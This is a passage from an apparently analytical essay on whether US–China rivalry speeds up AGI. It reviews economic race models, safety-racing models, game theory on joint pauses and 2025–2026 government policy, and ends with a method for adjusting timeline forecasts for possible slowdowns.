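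In this example, sabotage that destroyed half the hardware would do limited damage, because fourfold annual growth would replace it in six months. A war or blockade that stopped all new chips would do far more damage. It would leave only algorithms improving, which would lengthen the wait from 2.8 years to 6.3, and probably more, because researchers need hardware for their experiments.

### Do more rivals try harder?

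Economists have long asked whether rivalry raises spending. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models *n* identical firms competing for a prize that goes to the first to finish a project. Each firm invests an amount *x*, which gives it a constant hazard rate *h(x)* of finishing. As more firms join, each invests less because its chance of winning falls. The first success still comes sooner, because the extra projects more than offset the smaller investment in each.

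*Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption in Loury's model and reversed its result on effort. In Loury's model a firm pays all its costs at the start, while in Lee and Wilde's it also pays running costs until somebody wins. A rival that might finish soon shortens the time a firm expects to pay those running costs, which lowers the expected total cost of spending at a high rate.

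The table gives the solutions to both models for one simple case. The hazard rises with the square root of spending, firms discount the future at 5% a year, and the prize in each model is set so that a lone developer would expect to take ten years.

| Developers | Effort per developer, Loury | Expected wait, Loury | Effort per developer, Lee and Wilde | Expected wait, Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
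| 1 | 100 | 10 years | 100 | 10 years |
| 2 | 108 | 4.8 years | 212 | 3.4 years |
| 3 | 91 | 3.5 years | 270 | 2.0 years |
| 4 | 77 | 2.9 years | 301 | 1.4 years |

For two national programmes, the models' predictions differ less than their reputation suggests. In Loury's model, effort declines only once there are at least two rivals, and going from one to two can raise effort, as it does here. AI developers face both kinds of cost, since they pay for a data centre largely in advance but pay salaries and electricity bills until the race ends.

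The waits in this table are far too short to use as estimates for AGI. Both models treat each developer's luck as independent, so in Loury's model a second developer halves the wait even if nobody tries harder. If the same unsolved problem is holding back the United States and China, a second programme shortens the wait much less. Rivals may also have less reason to hurry when the loser can cheaply copy the winner, because finishing first is then worth less.

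*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players racing to a finishing line. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist, and competition can affect the winner's effort only in the first stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck. In this version, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes.

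Participants in laboratory experiments follow the 1987 model's predictions only loosely. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* found limited support for the model. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a similar experiment and found more agreement with the model. On average, tied players made the most effort and followers the least.

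The AI frontier kept advancing at a nearly steady pace after DeepSeek-R1 came close to it in January 2025, and as the gap widened over the next 16 months. If the pace of American progress depended on how close China was, it should have sped up and then slowed. But American labs were also racing each other, so a small effect of Chinese competition could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Safety when the race is close

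The best-known model of AI racing concerns safety rather than speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each of *n* teams a capability *c*, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

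If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety when that is above 1. If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. A leader that knows it is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. These are the resulting chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
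|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Once teams know their own strength, telling them about their rivals' increases the risk if they are bitter enemies but can reduce it if their enmity is milder, as in the last row.

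Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a much better chance of winning. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, where any lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the danger from states that learn they are close. They also find that risk rises if a loser's system can cause a disaster too, because losers tend to take fewer precautions than winners and each side relies on the other's precautions.

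This objection is convincing for the United States and China. Nobody thinks a lead of one ECI point settles the race, and a published lag of six or seven months could reassure an American government that believed China had caught up. Published estimates would not reassure OpenAI and Anthropic, because they really are close.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) also links unsafe development to the side that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a follower on moderately hostile terms with the leader holds back a risky technology until it has caught up.

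In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward.

Cutting corners could still delay AGI if it causes an accident. In the worked example, faster hardware growth saves 2.7 months. If the same rush added 23 percentage points to the chance of an accident that stopped every developer for a year, the expected delay would cancel that gain.

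### Can both sides stop?

People who think a race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this and lets readers enter their own probability of catastrophe.

Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the country that builds it safely and 0 to the loser, and a lasting joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.85, so each country would break the pause. With a 60% risk, racing alone is worth only 0.4, so each country prefers to keep the pause. But if the other side races, joining in is worth 0.2 and staying out is worth nothing. At that level of risk, each country wants to stop only if it trusts the other to stop.

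*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for firms when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits. If the firms can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the idea to governments, which choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. The outcome depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage, which ranges from none to winner-takes-all. Someone who expects AGI to bring military dominance will therefore be harder to persuade to support a moratorium than someone who expects the technology to spread.

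The most detailed analysis is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026). In its model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

Suppose both firms are level with the safety threshold. Moving at speed *g* together is worth at least as much to them as racing together if the effective yearly hazard of disaster is at least

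(1 − g)(α − β),

where α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability and β how fast they shrink with its rival's. If racing together would raise profits by 4% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, a hazard of 2% a year is enough. This alone doesn't make a pause stable, because a firm that breaks it also takes profit from the other.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In the worked example, a lasting agreement to move at half speed would extend the time from 2.8 years to 5.6, a much larger change than any increase in spending could make.

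Such restraint is harder when firms can hide their models, because a firm that keeps new capabilities secret for months can build a large lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous need not contradict this, since his teams choose once and can't react. Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes reactions, is the better guide to a US–China agreement, which would last years. However, they wrote about firms and say only that their results might apply to the two countries. They also assume that both players agree on the hazard, which the US and China may not.

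### What the governments said and did

American policy in 2025 mostly favoured speed. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. In July the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

Trump's policy on chip exports changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. The United States later tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad. Deliveries are a better guide for forecasters than announcements, because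 Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips.

China's published plans are more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also include using AI throughout the economy. Critics of the race framing can cite these documents as evidence that only one side has declared a race. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China also heavily supports its chip industry and published plans may leave out sensitive goals.

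In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. They also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition. Even if the government had done everything the letter asked, AGI would not have been delayed right away, because the letter asked for the means to slow development rather than for an immediate slowdown.

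According to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48, Trump said before his summit with Xi Jinping that he opposed new rules that might slow AI development, but that the authorities could intervene if necessary.

The United States and China agreed to talk at their summit from 23 to 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the American text uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House document didn't specify who would run the channel or which incidents must be reported through it.

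Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two countries also extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. The next dispute over trade, and perhaps over chips, could therefore come as early as January 2027.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

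On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He said that the dialogue had begun, that the two sides were setting up the channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its report agrees with the earlier statements. None of these commitments limits training, chips or the speed of research.

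The measured pace of AI development changed much less than the rhetoric. Training compute was already growing rapidly before the policies of 2025, so they can't have caused that growth. METR found that Anthropic was still moving unusually fast in October, after Amodei's call. For now, the dialogue matters mainly because it might lead to a stronger agreement. If it raises the chance of a one-year joint pause from 5% to 8%, it delays the expected date by 11 days.

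### Do Chinese releases move the expected date?

If Chinese competition speeds up AGI, forecasters might bring their dates forward when a strong Chinese model appears. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) has data that could partly test this. Björkegren studied 47 releases from November 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them with open weights, and recorded Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system from 15 business days before each release to 15 after. The date shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases.

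That result doesn't isolate China's effect, because Meta, Mistral and Google also released open models. Björkegren compared Chinese open models with other open models only for their effect on US government bond yields, and found no meaningful difference. The study therefore gives no evidence that Chinese releases move expected AGI dates, but it doesn't rule that out.

Splitting the AGI forecasts by country would be easy but probably wouldn't settle the question, because the sample has only nine Chinese releases and their time windows overlap. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so the 15 trading days after V3 are almost the same as the 15 before R1.

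The bond results are clearer but hard to interpret. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Björkegren lists several possible explanations, including different effects on investment and release dates coinciding by chance with other market movements. A forecaster can't infer from a change in bond yields whether traders now expect AGI sooner.

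### Timelines that assume no slowdown

Many published AGI forecasts don't account for deliberate slowdowns. Extending a trend line through ECI scores or METR's time horizons assumes that progress continues at the same pace. AI Impacts tells the researchers it surveys to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Forecasters often leave slowdowns out because they can estimate a technical trend from data, while the chance of a treaty is largely a political guess. Some also want to show what would happen if nobody acts.

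To convert such a timeline, let F(t) be the chance of AGI by date *t* without a slowdown. Then list possible delays *d*, give each a probability *p*, and add up:

P(AGI by t) = Σ p × F(t − d).

Suppose a forecast without a slowdown gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030 and 58% by the end of 2031. Suppose also that the forecaster sees a 70% chance of no delay, a 20% chance of a one-year delay and a 10% chance of a three-year delay. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.1 × 10%, or 44%, and the median moves from the end of 2030 to about August 2031.

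The conversion should change early dates less than late ones, because governments would need time to negotiate a pause, and a pause that starts after AGI arrives can't delay it. But a frightening advance shortly before AGI might make a pause more likely, so the forecaster may want to use different delay probabilities for different years.

Metaculus's dates don't need this correction. Its AGI questions don't exclude a slowdown, so forecasters should already have allowed for one, and correcting their dates would count it twice.

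The same method gives a better estimate of how rivalry changes the date, because rivalry's largest effect may be to prevent a pause. Suppose governments would have a 40% chance of agreeing to a one-year pause if they trusted each other, and rivalry cuts that to 10%. This 30-point drop brings the expected date forward by 3.6 months, more than the 2.7 months from faster hardware growth.
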